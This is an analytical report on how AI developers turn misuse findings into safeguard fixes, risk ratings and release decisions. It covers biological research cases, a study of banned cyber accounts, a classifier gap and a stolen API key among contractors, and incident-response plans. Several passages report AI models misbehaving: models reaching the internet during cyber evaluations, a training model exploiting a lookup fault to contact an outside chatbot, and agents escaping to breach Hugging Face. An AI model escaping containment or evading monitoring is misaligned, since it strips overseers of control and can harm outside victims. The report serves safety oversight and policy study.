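The biological cases that Anthropic published in September are the best public material for trying these steps. There were four besides the chikungunya platform. In one, a researcher outside the United States exchanged thousands of messages with Claude over several weeks while planning bird flu experiments. The work was on how the virus adapts to mammals, and it could help scientists recognise a dangerous natural strain early but could also help someone create one. In another, a reseller's customer used Claude to draft a complete grant application in about an hour.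 The proposed research was on the family of viruses that includes smallpox. The other two cases involved researchers who worked on venoms and toxins in state-supported programmes, largely with medical aims. One of them told Claude to keep the toxins' identities vague in progress reports.

Anthropic could not determine what any of these people intended, since a capable weapons developer would take care to sound like a vaccine developer. Anthropic treats open malice as a likely sign of an amateur. The scientists themselves may not know the purpose of their work. The Soviet Union's Biopreparat programme employed thousands of researchers, most of whom thought they were doing basic or defensive work. "What we don't know is if the research was meant to be weaponised," Klein said of the chikungunya case, according to Volz's New York Times report, *Anthropic says it blocked possible efforts to build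 biological weapons*.

Andrew Weber, a former US assistant secretary of defense who reviewed the findings before publication, went further than the evidence when he called them "chilling examples of state-sponsored biological weapons developers" using AI. Anthropic makes no such claim, and staff writing a memo to the risk assessors shouldn't either.

Uncertainty about a user's intent is a smaller problem for an assessor than for an investigator. An investigator deciding whether to ban someone may need to treat an honest scientist and a weapons developer differently. The assessor wants to know what the model can do for people with a certain level of training, and an honest virologist's exchanges with Claude are as good evidence of that as a malicious one's.

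The bird flu case bears most directly on an earlier risk judgement. Anthropic's tests had shown that its 2025 models, such as Claude Opus 4 and Claude Sonnet 4.5, were well below the point at which they could meaningfully help a sophisticated user with dangerous biological research, so it gave them lighter safeguards, aimed mostly at stopping novices from recreating known weapons. This followed the logic of its May 2025 policy, which allowed Anthropic to release a model under ASL-2, the lighter of its protection standards, if the model's abilities were "sufficiently far away" from the thresholds. Anthropic can no longer give that assurance for its most recent models, and has launched them with stronger safeguards.

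Those stronger safeguards kept the bird flu researcher on older, weaker models, Claude Sonnet 4 and then Claude Haiku 4.5. Anthropic rightly counts this as a success for its classifiers. But the main protection against a trained virologist on the weaker models was the judgement that the models were not good enough to help much, and little else would have stopped the researcher if that judgement was wrong.

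After examining the exchanges in detail, Anthropic estimated that Claude's help was mainly clerical, in data analysis, study design and ideas for experiments, which it said fits its understanding of what the two models can do. This supports the old judgement, though less strongly than it might seem. People who already believe that a model can't do expert biology may be inclined to describe its help as clerical, and "study design" could cover anything from formatting a table to choosing the right experiment. The researcher also thought the help was worth several weeks and thousands of messages. An outside virologist who read the exchanges without knowing which model had written them would give the assessors a more independent answer. The assessors could have included that answer in Anthropic's February Risk Report, which had a separate heading for the risks from models under ASL-2 protections.

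In the two toxin cases, Anthropic's biological classifier let most of the work through, as designed. It is meant to keep novices from obtaining known weapons of catastrophic potential, and these users were experts working on new compounds. An assessor could not count the answers they received as classifier failures, but could ask whether the classifier's threat model was too narrow.

Anthropic takes the five cases as evidence that state-linked research programmes with dangerous potential want American models and routinely evade the rules to get them, not as evidence that Claude is bringing a biological attack closer. This is useful to an assessor because a threat model has to include someone with a motive to use an AI model as well as a model that can help. The cases don't establish whether any model has crossed a capability threshold.

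### The study of 832 banned accounts

By contrast, Anthropic's *What we learned mapping a year's worth of AI-enabled cyber threats* (2026) covers many accounts but gives little information about each. The 832 accounts were "just a subset" of those Anthropic banned for malicious cyber activity in the year to March 2026. Anthropic chose the ones with enough detail to analyse the attackers' techniques thoroughly.

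Guru and colleagues picked out the techniques in a summary of each account's activity and matched them to MITRE ATT&CK, a standard catalogue of what cyberattackers do. This produced 13,873 observations of 482 techniques. They also gave each account a risk score from 0 to 100. Up to 35 points were for the attacker, including how clear their intent was, how skilled they seemed and how they avoided detection. Up to 35 more were for the model's capacity to enable the harm and the riskiness of the product used, and up to 30 were for the actual or potential impact.

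Two-thirds of the accounts (560) used Claude to develop malware. Only 54 used it for lateral movement (working deeper into a network after breaking in), but their average risk score was 56.4, compared with 46.8 for the whole group. The share of accounts that scored medium risk or higher rose from 33% in the first six months to 56% in the second.

The least skilled attackers used about 16 techniques on average, not many fewer than the roughly 20 used by the most skilled. The correlation between an attacker's technical skill and the rest of the risk score was only 0.28. Anthropic concludes that less sophisticated people can now have AI carry out work inside a network that used to require technical knowledge.

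That conclusion, that the model replaces expertise, is close to the kind of claim a capability threshold involves, but the study isn't designed to test it. Claude graded each attacker's skill from their prompts and use of tools, and an expert who delegates everything to an AI agent might look like a beginner. The score also reflects more than the model's contribution, so two people who got identical help could score differently because one stated their aims more openly. The study also has no comparison group of similar attackers without Claude.

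Anthropic acknowledges that better detection may have contributed to the rise from 33% to 56%. It also points to changes in what attackers did, such as an 8.9% rise in the use of Claude to find valid accounts inside a compromised system and an 8.6% fall in its use for phishing. This makes a real change more plausible, but the figures come from the same selected accounts. If Anthropic had become better at noticing activity inside networks, it would have caught more people doing it, and both the scores and the mix of techniques would have shifted even if attackers had not changed. Anthropic also released new models during the two halves of the year being compared, so the comparison can't show what any particular model added.

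Guru and colleagues list growth in the number of attackers using AI among their key findings, but a set of accounts chosen for the amount of detail cannot establish that growth. The set also can't show how common misuse is, because it includes only people Anthropic caught, and the published figures omit the number of bans or users it was drawn from. In addition, an account doesn't always correspond to one person. In a case from the September report, two linked units of Iran's security apparatus ran 16 Claude accounts.

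The study led Anthropic to improve its classifiers and begin developing ways to detect AI agents that carry out several stages of an attack on their own. Anthropic also used the findings to inform real-time blocking on its most capable models, and it is discussing with MITRE how the catalogue could cover such behaviour, which currently has no entry. This gap matters because the espionage campaign that Anthropic disrupted in November 2025 got the maximum score of 100 with 30 techniques, fewer than some low-risk accounts used. All the changes to Anthropic's own systems were to its safeguards, which is unsurprising because its Risk Reports have no chapter on cyber misuse.

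### An invented example

In a hypothetical example, a developer monitors its model for people seeking help with biological weapons. It bans 60 accounts from January to June, installs a better classifier in July, and bans 120 accounts from July to December. A director who sees only the two totals might conclude that misuse has doubled.

In fact, 200 people tried to misuse the model in each half of the year, though the developer can't know this. Bans doubled because the old classifier caught 30% of them and the new one catches 60%.

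Misuse could also grow without a rise in bans. If the number of people had doubled to 400 but they had learned to hide well enough that the developer caught only 15%, it would again have banned 60 and the chart would have looked flat.

The developer can partly resolve this by leaving the old classifier running in the background after July. If the old classifier would have caught about 60 people on its own in the second half, the rise is probably due to the new classifier. The developer could also run the new classifier on any exchanges it still has from the spring. Neither check would find people whom both classifiers miss.

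The number of bans matters much less to a risk assessor than the few cases that remain after staff review the flags. In this example, the second half of the year goes as follows.

| Stage (invented figures) | Number left |
|---|---|
| Flags raised by the classifier | 4,000 |
| Flags left after reviewers dismiss coursework, fiction and ordinary laboratory work | 900 |
| Accounts behind those flags, all of which the developer bans | 120 |
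| Accounts that got substantial answers and not just refusals | 36 |
| Accounts whose answers concerned a weapon in the threat model | 12 |
| Accounts with enough stored text to judge | 7 |
| Accounts that got help a specialist thinks they could not easily have found elsewhere | 3 |
| Accounts whose user had only basic training | 1 |

Two of the final three users were trained biologists, so their cases belong with the threshold for novel weapons. The memo on known weapons would cover only the third user, a novice. If the developer's assessment assumed that novices always get stuck at a certain stage, and this one got past it with the model's help, that account matters more than the other 119.

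The memo should also mention the five accounts that staff set aside because too little text survived. Those users may just have been customers of a service that doesn't store text, but they may also have been the most careful people in the group.

### Are the data too biased to use?

A sceptical assessor could object that nobody should make a threshold decision on evidence from bans and investigations. Investigators see only the people they catch, and they tend to write up the most striking cases. They rarely learn whether the user's project worked, and users lie. A developer that searched harder would find more alarming cases and might have to restrict its model, while a careless competitor with an equally capable model would find nothing and change nothing. A laboratory trial avoids most of these problems because the researchers choose the participants, give only some of them the model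 and compare the results.

The objection is right about rates, because ban counts can't show what share of novices would succeed with the model, or whether misuse is growing, unless the developer also knows how much misuse it misses. But a single case can refute some assumptions in a risk assessment, such as the one in the invented example about where novices get stuck. A novice who got further refutes that assumption regardless of how the developer found them or how many others it missed.

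To use a ban or investigation as evidence about a capability threshold, the developer would need the full exchanges, reliable evidence of the person's background, and some sign that the work succeeded outside the chat. Even then, the person might be an unusually gifted novice. Because the threshold is about a class of people, one success would not prove that the model had crossed it. But it would remove an argument that the model had not crossed it, and the assessor would have to find a better argument or raise the rating.

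Tests have weaknesses too. Axios' *Anthropic sees AI risks rising, no plan to release stronger "Model 2"* (2026) reports that Anthropic was less confident in its August assessment of an unreleased model than in earlier ones, because its most concrete task-based tests no longer captured increases in its models' abilities. A developer in that position has more reason to look at what customers achieve with its models, although Anthropic's statement was not about weapons.

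Field cases and tests are most useful together. Once investigators have found a novice who got further than expected, testers can give the same task to twenty people with similar training, half of them with the model, and see whether that half gets further. Without the case, the testers might never have thought to try that task.

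## When has evidence from deployment changed a risk rating, a safeguard or a release?

Developers often improve their safeguards after finding misuse, but no public case clearly shows a developer changing a risk rating, a capability threshold or a release because it had caught people misusing a model. Anthropic came closest in August 2026, when it corrected the biological risk rating it had published in February. But it made the correction because of a gap in its own protections, and when its staff looked for misuse that those protections had missed, they found none that clearly worried them.

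A change made after a developer finds misuse may have another cause. For example, a developer could ban a group of hackers in March, then restrict a model in April because of unrelated test results. The evidence that misuse led to a change is strong if the developer gives the misuse as its reason, but weak if only the timing fits, because large developers often ban accounts and change safeguards.

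### How Anthropic corrected its February rating

In the February Risk Report, Anthropic rated the risk from known chemical and biological weapons "very low but not negligible". It based this rating partly on classifiers that block dangerous answers and on manual vetting of any users it exempted from them. When Anthropic first deployed the classifiers, it limited exemptions to organisations that it already knew and that passed checks on their legitimacy, security and record of following its rules (*Activating AI Safety Level 3 Protections*, 2025).

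In practice, about 50,000 other people had the same exemption without Anthropic's knowledge. They were contractors who talked to Claude and rated its answers on Anthropic's human feedback platforms. According to The Next Web, the biological classifiers did not run on any of this traffic from May 2025 until April 2026. The contractors had around 133 million exchanges with Anthropic's models in that time.

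Outside vendors had vetted the contractors, and many had no screening that could have stopped even the least sophisticated attackers in Anthropic's threat models. Most contractors could hold open-ended conversations with the models rather than only rate a fixed set of answers. Anthropic acknowledged in a footnote that, before April 2026, a malicious person could probably have got a job with one of the vendors, for example as a red-teamer.

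The cause was a technical flag meant only for internal use. It turned off both the blocking and the logging, so the classifiers' alerts never reached anyone who could review them. Anthropic's investigators therefore had almost no chance of finding misuse on these platforms unless they went back to the raw transcripts. The lack of reports about the contractors was not evidence that there was no misuse, though an assessor in February could have found it reassuring.

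Anthropic discovered the problem after it published the February report, as Clubic's *Anthropic découvre un trou de 11 mois dans la sécurité* also reports. Neither Clubic nor The Next Web names the team that found it or the first person the team told. The chief executive and the Responsible Scaling Officer must have known by August, because they approve each Risk Report.

### What the retrospective review found

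Anthropic had Claude Sonnet 5 review everything the contractors and other users of the platforms had typed during the eleven months and flag harmful biological content. It flagged 1,197 transcripts as high risk. Anthropic's own teams, who used the same infrastructure, had produced 757 of them, and red-teaming exercises had produced another 378. Staff read all 62 remaining transcripts, along with 30 red-teaming transcripts chosen at random. They found no clearly concerning misuse, only a handful of conversations that might have had both harmless and harmful uses.

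Anthropic concluded that the gap was very unlikely to have increased real-world risk, partly because most of the conversations were short. This fits the threat model it described in May 2025, in which a model would contribute to the danger mostly by helping with long processes over repeated interactions. A short chat gives little opportunity for that, but a careful person could have split the work among many short chats, and a reviewer looking at one transcript at a time might not connect them.

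The red-teaming transcripts are a bigger weakness. Red-teamers ask for dangerous information as part of their job, so a malicious contractor could have passed off harmful requests as work, and Anthropic had named the role as a likely way for a malicious actor to get access. Suppose staff drew the 30 transcripts from the 378 flagged ones and found nothing wrong. At 95% confidence, up to about 34 of the 378 could still have been malicious. The true number is probably far smaller, since most red-teamers were presumably doing the work vendors paid them for, but reading all 378 would have been a small job compared with the rest of the review.

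Despite the reassuring result, Anthropic raised its assessment of the risk its models had posed in February from very low to low. It explained that the February report had not treated the human feedback platforms as a place where risk could arise, and that the discovery made it more likely that Anthropic had other, similar problems it did not know about. The Next Web reports the new rating as "low", and Clubic as "low but not negligible".

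Both reasons hold even if nobody misused the platforms. The clean review limits how much harm this gap could have done, but it doesn't show how many other gaps there are. After finding that one of its main protections had been switched off for eleven months, Anthropic should trust the others a little less.

The evidence of cause is strong here because Anthropic explained in its own risk assessment why the earlier rating was wrong. Anthropic fixed the safeguard in April by switching the classifiers on, and published the changed rating about four months later, on 14 August. It says it discloses such failures partly so that other developers will check for the same gaps. The Next Web points out that no rival has published anything comparable about its own safeguards, so the lack of corrected ratings elsewhere may only mean that other companies have not looked for such failures or have not disclosed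 them.

### The contractors who obtained an API key

Some contractors also got access to models they were not supposed to use. In April 2026, an outsider told Anthropic that a few people at data-labelling vendors had exploited a flaw to get an API key, a code that lets software send requests to a model. They had used it for purposes outside their assigned work. They could access models including Mythos Preview, one of Anthropic's most capable at the time, which was running without classifiers that block biological answers.

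Anthropic contained the problem within 90 minutes of learning about it and closed the route the same day. Nobody took the model's weights, reached customers' data or broke into the company's core networks. The 90 minutes are a good measure of how quickly Anthropic can respond, but they don't include the time before it knew about the problem. The route had been open for several weeks, including about two with Mythos Preview, when the company learned of it from someone else.

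Anthropic included the incident in the August Risk Report, so a finding about real people breaking the rules did reach the risk assessment. There is no sign that it changed a rating by itself. Anthropic said it corrected the February rating because of the classifier gap, and the contractors' access came to light two months after the February report. The incident was followed by a safeguard fix, and there is strong evidence that it caused the fix.

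The incident was also not quite a misuse finding. The contractors used the models without permission, but neither The Next Web nor Clubic reports what they asked the models for, and they may only have wanted free access to a good model. The incident matters to an assessor mainly because Anthropic had conceded that a malicious person could get hired by one of its vendors. That possibility was hypothetical, but the API key showed that some of the vendors' hires were willing to break the rules and knew how to.

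### A second rating that went up

According to rud.is' *Anthropic's August 2026 Risk Report* (2026), a cybersecurity blogger's reading of the report, two of Anthropic's four risk ratings rose in August, and neither is above low. Anthropic attributed the increase in one of them, the misalignment rating, to recent disclosures about how models had behaved in cybersecurity evaluations. Those incidents were caused by the models, not by people misusing them.

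Anthropic's incidents involved three models and dated back to April. Anthropic began reviewing transcripts on 23 July and stopped all its cyber evaluations the same day, after identifying cases in which Claude might have reached the internet. Mowshowitz objects that the company noticed none of this until events at OpenAI prompted it to look, and asks how it can be sure it would notice something worse. Newton (2026) reports in *The Hugging Face attack was worse than we thought* that OpenAI changed its research infrastructure, testing and monitoring after the breach.

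Anthropic states the link between the incidents and the rating itself, so the evidence for it is strong. But Anthropic also wrote that its arguments probably still supported a rating of "very low", and that it had chosen "low" because it was less certain. In its review of the chapter, Claude reported that senior people at the company had argued on both sides. An incident can therefore change a rating by making assessors doubt their own reasoning, even if it doesn't persuade them that the models are more dangerous.

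The August report covers events up to 15 July, and Anthropic started its transcript review eight days later. If the disclosures it had in mind included its own incidents, Anthropic accepted evidence from after the cut-off and changed a rating within about three weeks. It could choose to do the same for an alarming misuse finding. But outsiders can't tell how complete the evidence was. Rep. Casar's office complained in September that Anthropic had not answered a question about how often its internally deployed models had acted outside their authorised containers in the past year.

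### What happened to GTG-1002

Of all the misuse findings, GTG-1002 should have been the most likely to change a risk rating. GTG stands for Generative Threat Group, Anthropic's label for actors it has seen abusing AI. Anthropic detected this group in mid-September 2025 and disclosed the case that November, describing a Chinese state-sponsored espionage campaign against roughly thirty organisations. The attackers used Claude Code for most of the work of breaking in and made a few important decisions themselves. A small number of the break-ins succeeded.

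The case has much of what an assessor needs, including the attackers' exchanges with the model and evidence that the attacks succeeded against real victims. Because a state backed the attackers, the case can't show what a novice could do, but it is good evidence of how much of a skilled team's labour the model could replace.

Anthropic's Threat Intelligence team investigated the campaign, and the company banned the accounts, told the affected organisations and worked with the authorities. It also expanded its detection and developed better classifiers. There is strong evidence that the campaign prompted these safeguard changes, because Anthropic announced them as its response.

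Later uses of the campaign in risk assessments are harder to find. The campaign came too late for the main draft of Anthropic's pilot risk report, completed on 20 August (Anthropic, 2025), and that report was about misaligned models anyway. Anthropic could have mentioned the campaign as background in its February 2026 Risk Report, but that report had no cyber misuse rating for the campaign to change.

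Anthropic could also cite the GTG-1002 campaign in the system cards it has published since then. But without a threshold for cyber misuse in its Responsible Scaling Policy, the company could not have based any determination under that policy on the campaign, however seriously it took it.

The study of 832 banned accounts clearly includes the campaign, and Anthropic improved its classifiers and detection again after that study. The campaign was the most serious hacking case Anthropic had disclosed by then, and it informed research and twice led to safeguard improvements. It may also have made the company more cautious about releasing models that are good at hacking, but no public determination depends on it.

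### Safeguards change in both directions

Google followed the same pattern in responding to malware called PROMPTFLUX, by having DeepMind strengthen its classifiers and the model itself. Anthropic's investigations of weapons development and surveillance also fit the pattern, although they led its Frontier Red Team to build new evaluations as well. Anthropic says it regularly updates its usage policy and classifiers based on how people use its models.

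Evidence from users can also lead a developer to relax a safeguard. After launching Claude Fable 5, Anthropic revised its written rules for what its biology classifier should block, taking care to allow harmless uses. It asked experts inside and outside the company for feedback, retrained the classifier, and checked that it still generally caught harmful and dual-use research. Anthropic says that because of these changes, the classifier blocks far fewer harmless biology requests than it did at launch. Complaints from blocked customers probably contributed, but the evidence for this is only moderate. The revision came after launch, and Anthropic had promised in May 2025 to collect feedback on harmless requests blocked by mistake.

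Changing a capability threshold needs much more care because it affects what counts as dangerous for every later model. Anthropic lists two revised thresholds in the August Risk Report, one for automated AI research and one for novel weapons. The novel weapons threshold is now worded more narrowly, and no public evidence indicates that a misuse finding prompted the change. The September biological cases, which Scripps News' *Anthropic says it blocked possible attempts to use AI to develop bioweapons* summarises, became public after the change.

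### Did OpenAI's High ratings rest on misuse?

Developers have on several occasions tightened the conditions for releasing a model. These decisions appear to be based mainly on tests before release. The best documented is Anthropic's decision about Claude Opus 4 in May 2025.

Claude Sonnet 3.7 had been far enough below the threshold for known weapons to need only basic protections. But it had improved on some tests related to biological weapons, so Anthropic decided to prepare stronger protections for its next model before it knew whether they were necessary. That model, Opus 4, did clearly better on some of those tests, and some of the outside experts who tested it said it behaved differently from any model they had seen. Anthropic could not rule out that Opus 4 needed the stronger protections, so it released the model with them. It said it might remove them if further testing showed that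 Opus 4 was below the threshold.

Anthropic did not cite a misuse finding among its reasons for this decision. In a footnote, however, it promised that monitoring traffic on its platforms would help it judge some uncertain parts of its threat models, such as how long someone would need access to a model to get real help and how many potential attackers there are. Its current policy links monitoring to risk assessment less specifically. Anthropic published the footnote the same month that the gap in monitoring its contractors began.

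In July 2025, OpenAI treated ChatGPT agent, a version of ChatGPT that can carry out tasks on a computer, as High in biology. In February 2026, it treated GPT-5.3-Codex, a programming model, as High in cybersecurity, the first of its models to be treated that way. OpenAI described both decisions as precautions because it could not rule out that the models had reached the High threshold.

The biological decision fits a pattern across the industry. In *2026 International AI Safety Report Charts Rapid Changes and Emerging Risks* (2026), the Office of the Chair of the International AI Safety Report describes several companies releasing models with heightened safeguards in 2025, after pre-release tests could not rule out that the models would meaningfully help novices seeking biological weapons. It doesn't name the companies, but the releases of ChatGPT agent and Claude Opus 4 both match the description.

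The evidence that tests, rather than misuse, led to GPT-5.3-Codex's rating is more indirect. OpenAI bases such ratings on its Capabilities Reports, which consist mostly of test results. The model also had no customers yet, so any evidence of misuse would have had to come from older models. What OpenAI had published about hackers by then did not obviously support a higher rating. For example, OpenAI saw no sign in the phishing operation it described in October 2025 that the attackers' use of its model had taken them beyond well-known techniques.

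Judging by the public record, both ratings were probably based on tests, and there is no evidence that misuse findings played a part. Investigators may still have influenced either rating in private. A cyber specialist who had spent months reading attackers' conversations would probably interpret a borderline test score differently from someone who had not.

It makes sense for developers to rely on tests before release, because waiting for misuse before strengthening a new model's protections would be too late for the first victims. The weakness appears after release, when the company has evidence of how customers use the model but no launch is forcing anyone to review its risk rating.

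### Releases that governments and companies held back

Governments can also restrict a release. In June 2026 the White House told OpenAI not to release GPT-5.6 to the public yet. According to Hashim's *GPT-5.6 gets the Fable treatment*, OpenAI's chief executive told staff that the government would approve access customer by customer during a preview period. The Office of the National Cyber Director and the Office of Science and Technology Policy reportedly made the decision because of the same hacking concerns that had blocked the deployment of Anthropic's Fable earlier that month. The delay was also reportedly meant to give the government time to finish building its own system for testing models. Hashim mentions no specific misuse case.

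Anthropic's unreleased Model 2 is even less informative. Axios quotes the company as saying it has no current plans to release the model externally. Mowshowitz suggests several good reasons this could be the case, including that Anthropic built it for internal work or that it is too dangerous to sell. As far as outsiders know, Anthropic did not cancel a planned release, so the table below leaves Model 2 out.

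Both times Anthropic raised a rating, events had undermined something its assessors relied on. They had assumed that the biological classifiers covered everyone who needed them, and trusted their own ability to notice when a model misbehaved. A misuse finding would be most likely to change a rating if it also undermined something assessors relied on, for instance by contradicting a written assumption about how far novices get. GTG-1002 contradicted nothing in the February Risk Report, because the report contained no claim about how much Claude helps hackers.

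The table lists the cases with a known outcome. "Changed release" includes releasing a model under stronger protections than its predecessors had.

| Finding and date | Who received it | What changed | Outcome | Evidence of cause |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Biological classifiers off for contractors; found after the February 2026 report | Authors and approvers of the August Risk Report | Classifiers switched on; February rating corrected | Safeguard fix and changed rating | Strong |
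| Contractors with an API key; April 2026 | Anthropic, from an outside tip | Access closed; incident included in the August report | Safeguard fix | Strong |
| Models' behaviour in cyber evaluations; disclosures in summer 2026 | Authors and approvers of the August Risk Report | Misalignment rating raised | Changed rating | Strong |
| GTG-1002; September 2025 | Anthropic's Threat Intelligence team | Better classifiers and detection | Safeguard fix | Strong |
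| 832 banned accounts; March 2025 to March 2026 | Anthropic's investigators and safeguards staff | Better classifiers and detection | Safeguard fix | Strong |
| Weapons and surveillance cases; published September 2026 | Anthropic's safeguards staff and Frontier Red Team | Stronger safeguards; new evaluations | Safeguard fix | Strong |
| PROMPTFLUX malware; reported November 2025 | Google DeepMind | Stronger classifiers and model | Safeguard fix | Strong |
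| Tests of Claude Opus 4; May 2025 | Anthropic's decision-makers | Release with stronger protections | Changed release | Strong, for tests |
| Concern about ChatGPT agent and biology; July 2025 | OpenAI's Safety Advisory Group and leadership, under its framework | Release treated as High | Changed release | Moderate, for tests |
| Concern about GPT-5.3-Codex and hacking; February 2026 | OpenAI's Safety Advisory Group and leadership, under its framework | Release treated as High | Changed release | Moderate, for tests |
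| Concern about GPT-5.6 and hacking; June 2026 | Two White House offices | Public release delayed | Changed release | Moderate, for government concern |

Four of these eleven cases began with misuse findings. All four led to safeguard fixes, but no misuse finding changed a rating, a threshold or a release. Anthropic changed two ratings, one because of a safeguard gap and the other because of incidents that models had caused. Four releases changed, three probably because of tests and the fourth because of a government's concern about what a model could do.

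## How does an urgent finding reach someone who can act?

Some findings can't wait for the next risk assessment. If an investigator learns on a Saturday night that a customer is close to making a pathogen, someone has to be able to cut that customer off, and perhaps restrict the model for everyone, before Monday. Anthropic and OpenAI have both published parts of their emergency plans, which resemble those in computer security, where companies have decades of practice. The plans focus on stopping the harm and cover much less about how to get the people who rate the risk to reassess it.

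### How computer security teams run an incident

When a company detects a break-in, the first person to examine the alert gives it a severity level. The labels vary, but the highest level typically means an attacker is harming customers right now, and the lowest means a fault can wait for office hours. The level determines who gets a phone call and how soon they must answer. Staff can change it as they learn more, but it is usually better to start too high because an unnecessary call does less harm than a late one.

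In a severe incident, an on-call employee becomes the incident commander and directs the response. The commander need not be senior. The company has agreed in advance that during the incident he or she can pull engineers off other work, and often take a product offline, without first finding an executive to approve it. At the end of a shift, the commander hands over to a named successor so that one person is always in charge.

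Laws and company policies also set fixed deadlines for telling others. European data protection law, for example, generally gives a company 72 hours after learning of a personal data breach to notify the regulator. Many companies set shorter deadlines for telling their own executives, so employees don't have to decide whether the news is bad enough to report.

Once the team has contained the incident, it writes a review with a timeline, the causes, and a list of fixes, each with an owner and a due date. Good reviews avoid blaming individuals, because people who expect punishment leave things out.

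### Why misuse is harder to contain

Calling misuse "contained" may mean only that the company has stopped contributing to it. After a break-in, a company can check its own machines to see whether the attacker has gone. With misuse, the victims may be in another country, and the user keeps whatever the model has already provided. The weapons group in Yemen still had its simulation software after Anthropic banned the group, and the operator of the chikungunya platform was back within days.

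Severity is also harder to judge in biological cases than in security ones. A security team can usually start from damage it can observe, but a biological case is most worth acting on before anyone is hurt. At that stage, the danger depends on what the user intends and can do in a laboratory, and an on-call engineer can't work that out from a conversation about cell cultures. The company also needs a biologist on call, and a rule for what to do if the biologist is unsure.

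The evidence in a misuse case is a private conversation, and most people whom classifiers flag are innocent. The person running a security incident can bring in anyone who might help, but in a misuse case each additional person who reads the conversation intrudes further on the customer's privacy. If the customer uses a service that stores no text, there may be nothing to read.

The possible responses also differ widely in how much they disrupt customers. *Deployment corrections* (O'Brien, Ee and Williams, 2023) proposed that developers prepare a range of restrictions before they need them, up to an emergency shutdown of a model. Banning an account affects one customer, but withdrawing a feature could break products that thousands of businesses have built on it, so an on-call employee would understandably hesitate. Unless the company has decided in advance who may withdraw a feature, the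 decision will go up to an executive when there is least time to explain it.

### Anthropic's rapid response

Anthropic's published procedure mainly covers jailbreaks. When it introduced stronger protections in May 2025, Anthropic promised to sort newly discovered jailbreaks by severity and reinforce its classifiers against them "within days to weeks", depending on the threat. In one technique, a language model writes many variations on the attack, and Anthropic trains a classifier to block them. The company's research found that this greatly reduces the success of similar attacks and has a smaller effect on less similar ones.

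Days to weeks is a reasonable time for a lasting repair, but too slow for the Saturday night case. Anthropic can act faster against individuals by banning them, and it reserves the right to switch the classifiers back on for an exempted customer if it finds misuse. It also cut off the contractors' unauthorised access within 90 minutes of hearing about it. But its offline monitors cannot interrupt a conversation, so a user may have finished before anyone reads the exchange.

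Anthropic doesn't name anyone in this procedure who may restrict a model or feature for all customers. The Responsible Scaling Officer approves relevant deployment decisions, so that decision would presumably go to the officer or the chief executive. In its 2024 plans, Anthropic promised protocols for escalating unclear cases to human reviewers, but didn't specify who the reviewers would be or how quickly they must respond.

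The rapid-response procedure also has no step that sends a review to the people who write the Risk Report. They have to ask the response team about universal jailbreaks, which Anthropic considered in its February rating for known weapons, but they have no similar reason to ask about other incidents.

### OpenAI's incident plan

OpenAI has an AI Safety Incident Response Plan, separate from its plan for cybersecurity incidents. According to OpenAI, reports can come from automated monitoring, employees, users, regulators or the press. Staff decide whether the event qualifies as an incident, assign a severity and notify the "appropriate internal teams". Response teams then contain the incident and investigate its cause, scope and impact.

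This closely follows the computer security model, and its scope is broad enough to include misuse. But OpenAI's public summary doesn't define the severity levels, give time limits or name a commander, so an outsider can't tell who could withdraw a ChatGPT feature at night.

The summary is also weak on what happens after an incident. OpenAI "may also conduct a retrospective if needed" to record lessons and deal with unfinished work, but it doesn't promise to send the results to the Safety Advisory Group (SAG) or to the people who rate each risk. An incident could still prompt a new assessment, because OpenAI may run a lighter set of tests when it has reason to believe that a model's risk profile has materially changed, and use them to decide whether the model needs more protections or an updated report. A bad enough incident would be such a reason, but someone on the response team would have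 to think of requesting the tests.

OpenAI is much more specific about stopping its own research. *Stopped in 35 secs* (Raj, 2026) describes Control Room, a system OpenAI announced in November. Each research job gets an identification number, and the software that runs the models checks that number before producing any output. If a monitoring system or a researcher cancels the job, the models stop answering it within 35 seconds. If Control Room fails, the models refuse every request.

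The 35 seconds start when Control Room receives the instruction. As CIOL's *OpenAI Builds 35-Second Kill Switch for Risky AI Research* points out, someone or something must first decide to intervene, and OpenAI has given no figures for how often it has used the system or how many false alarms have stopped a job.

An incident on 20 September gives some idea of how long the decision can take. A model in training exploited a fault in the system that looks up internet addresses and sent questions to an outside chatbot. According to 日本時事新聞's *OpenAI、開発中AIの安全策を3段階で公表 訓練はネット遮断、停止は35秒以内* (2026), a Japanese news report, OpenAI's monitors flagged this within 15 minutes and a person began reviewing the alert three minutes later, but the job ran until two and a half hours had passed. Most of that time passed after the review began, though some of the delay may have been technical, because OpenAI had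 not yet announced Control Room. OpenAI then stopped training and evaluating its most capable models until 1 October while it looked for the cause.

OpenAI tested its new monitoring by replaying recorded activity from the July attack on Hugging Face. Business Today's *OpenAI strengthens AI safety checks after models attempt unexpected actions during training* reports that the system alerted the security team about 30 minutes after the agents escaped, more than 30 hours before they had breached Hugging Face in the real incident. OpenAI built these safeguards after the attack, so they should do well on this test. It would still be useful for a developer to replay an old misuse case, and the developer could measure how long the finding takes to reach someone who can restrict the model.

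Control Room covers research, while most misuse by customers happens on the public service. Raj notes that OpenAI has separate systems for taking down a public model. According to 日本時事新聞, OpenAI also uses AI agents and human reviewers to look for customers involved in cyber or biological misuse, and they can combine evidence from several accounts. Neither source includes a time limit for acting on what the reviewers find.

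### Six days to disclose, for misalignment

In its November post, OpenAI also promised to investigate any safeguard failure, whether or not it caused harm, and to disclose it where possible and appropriate. The disclosure process dates from September. Fried and Sabin (2026), in *OpenAI discloses six new safety incidents*, report that any employee can flag suspected misalignment for the safety and alignment teams to review. OpenAI then publishes the case within six business days if it is ready, or within twelve if it needs a minor investigation. Complex cases, usually involving other organisations, take longer, and legal or security obligations can delay the details.

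These are the firmest internal deadlines in either company's published arrangements. They should prevent delays like the eleven months that passed before the public heard of an October 2025 incident, the earliest of the six that OpenAI disclosed with the new process.

Senior safety and alignment leaders decide whether a case needs further investigation, according to The Indian Express' *OpenAI discloses new AI misalignment incidents*. If people disagree about publishing it, SAG decides, according to 日本時事新聞. SAG is therefore sure to hear about disputed cases, but an alarming case could bypass it if everyone agrees to publish. The process is for misalignment, so an investigator who catches a customer making a weapon can't use it to trigger a six-day deadline.

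### What the law requires, and how fast

Legal deadlines for reporting incidents are harder to ignore than a developer's internal ones. California's SB 53, in force since January 2026, requires developers of frontier models to report critical safety incidents to the state's Office of Emergency Services. Developers that have signed the European Union's code of practice for general-purpose AI must report serious incidents to the EU's AI Office. New York's RAISE Act, which takes effect on 1 January 2027, sets a 72-hour reporting deadline. The governor's office said the 72 hours start when the developer determines that an incident has occurred.

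| Rule | What the developer must report | Deadline for the first report |
|---|---|---|
| SB 53 (California) | A critical safety incident | 15 days after discovery |
| SB 53 (California) | A critical safety incident that poses an imminent risk of death or serious injury | 24 hours, to a suitable authority such as the police |
| EU code of practice | Serious and irreversible disruption of critical infrastructure | 2 days |
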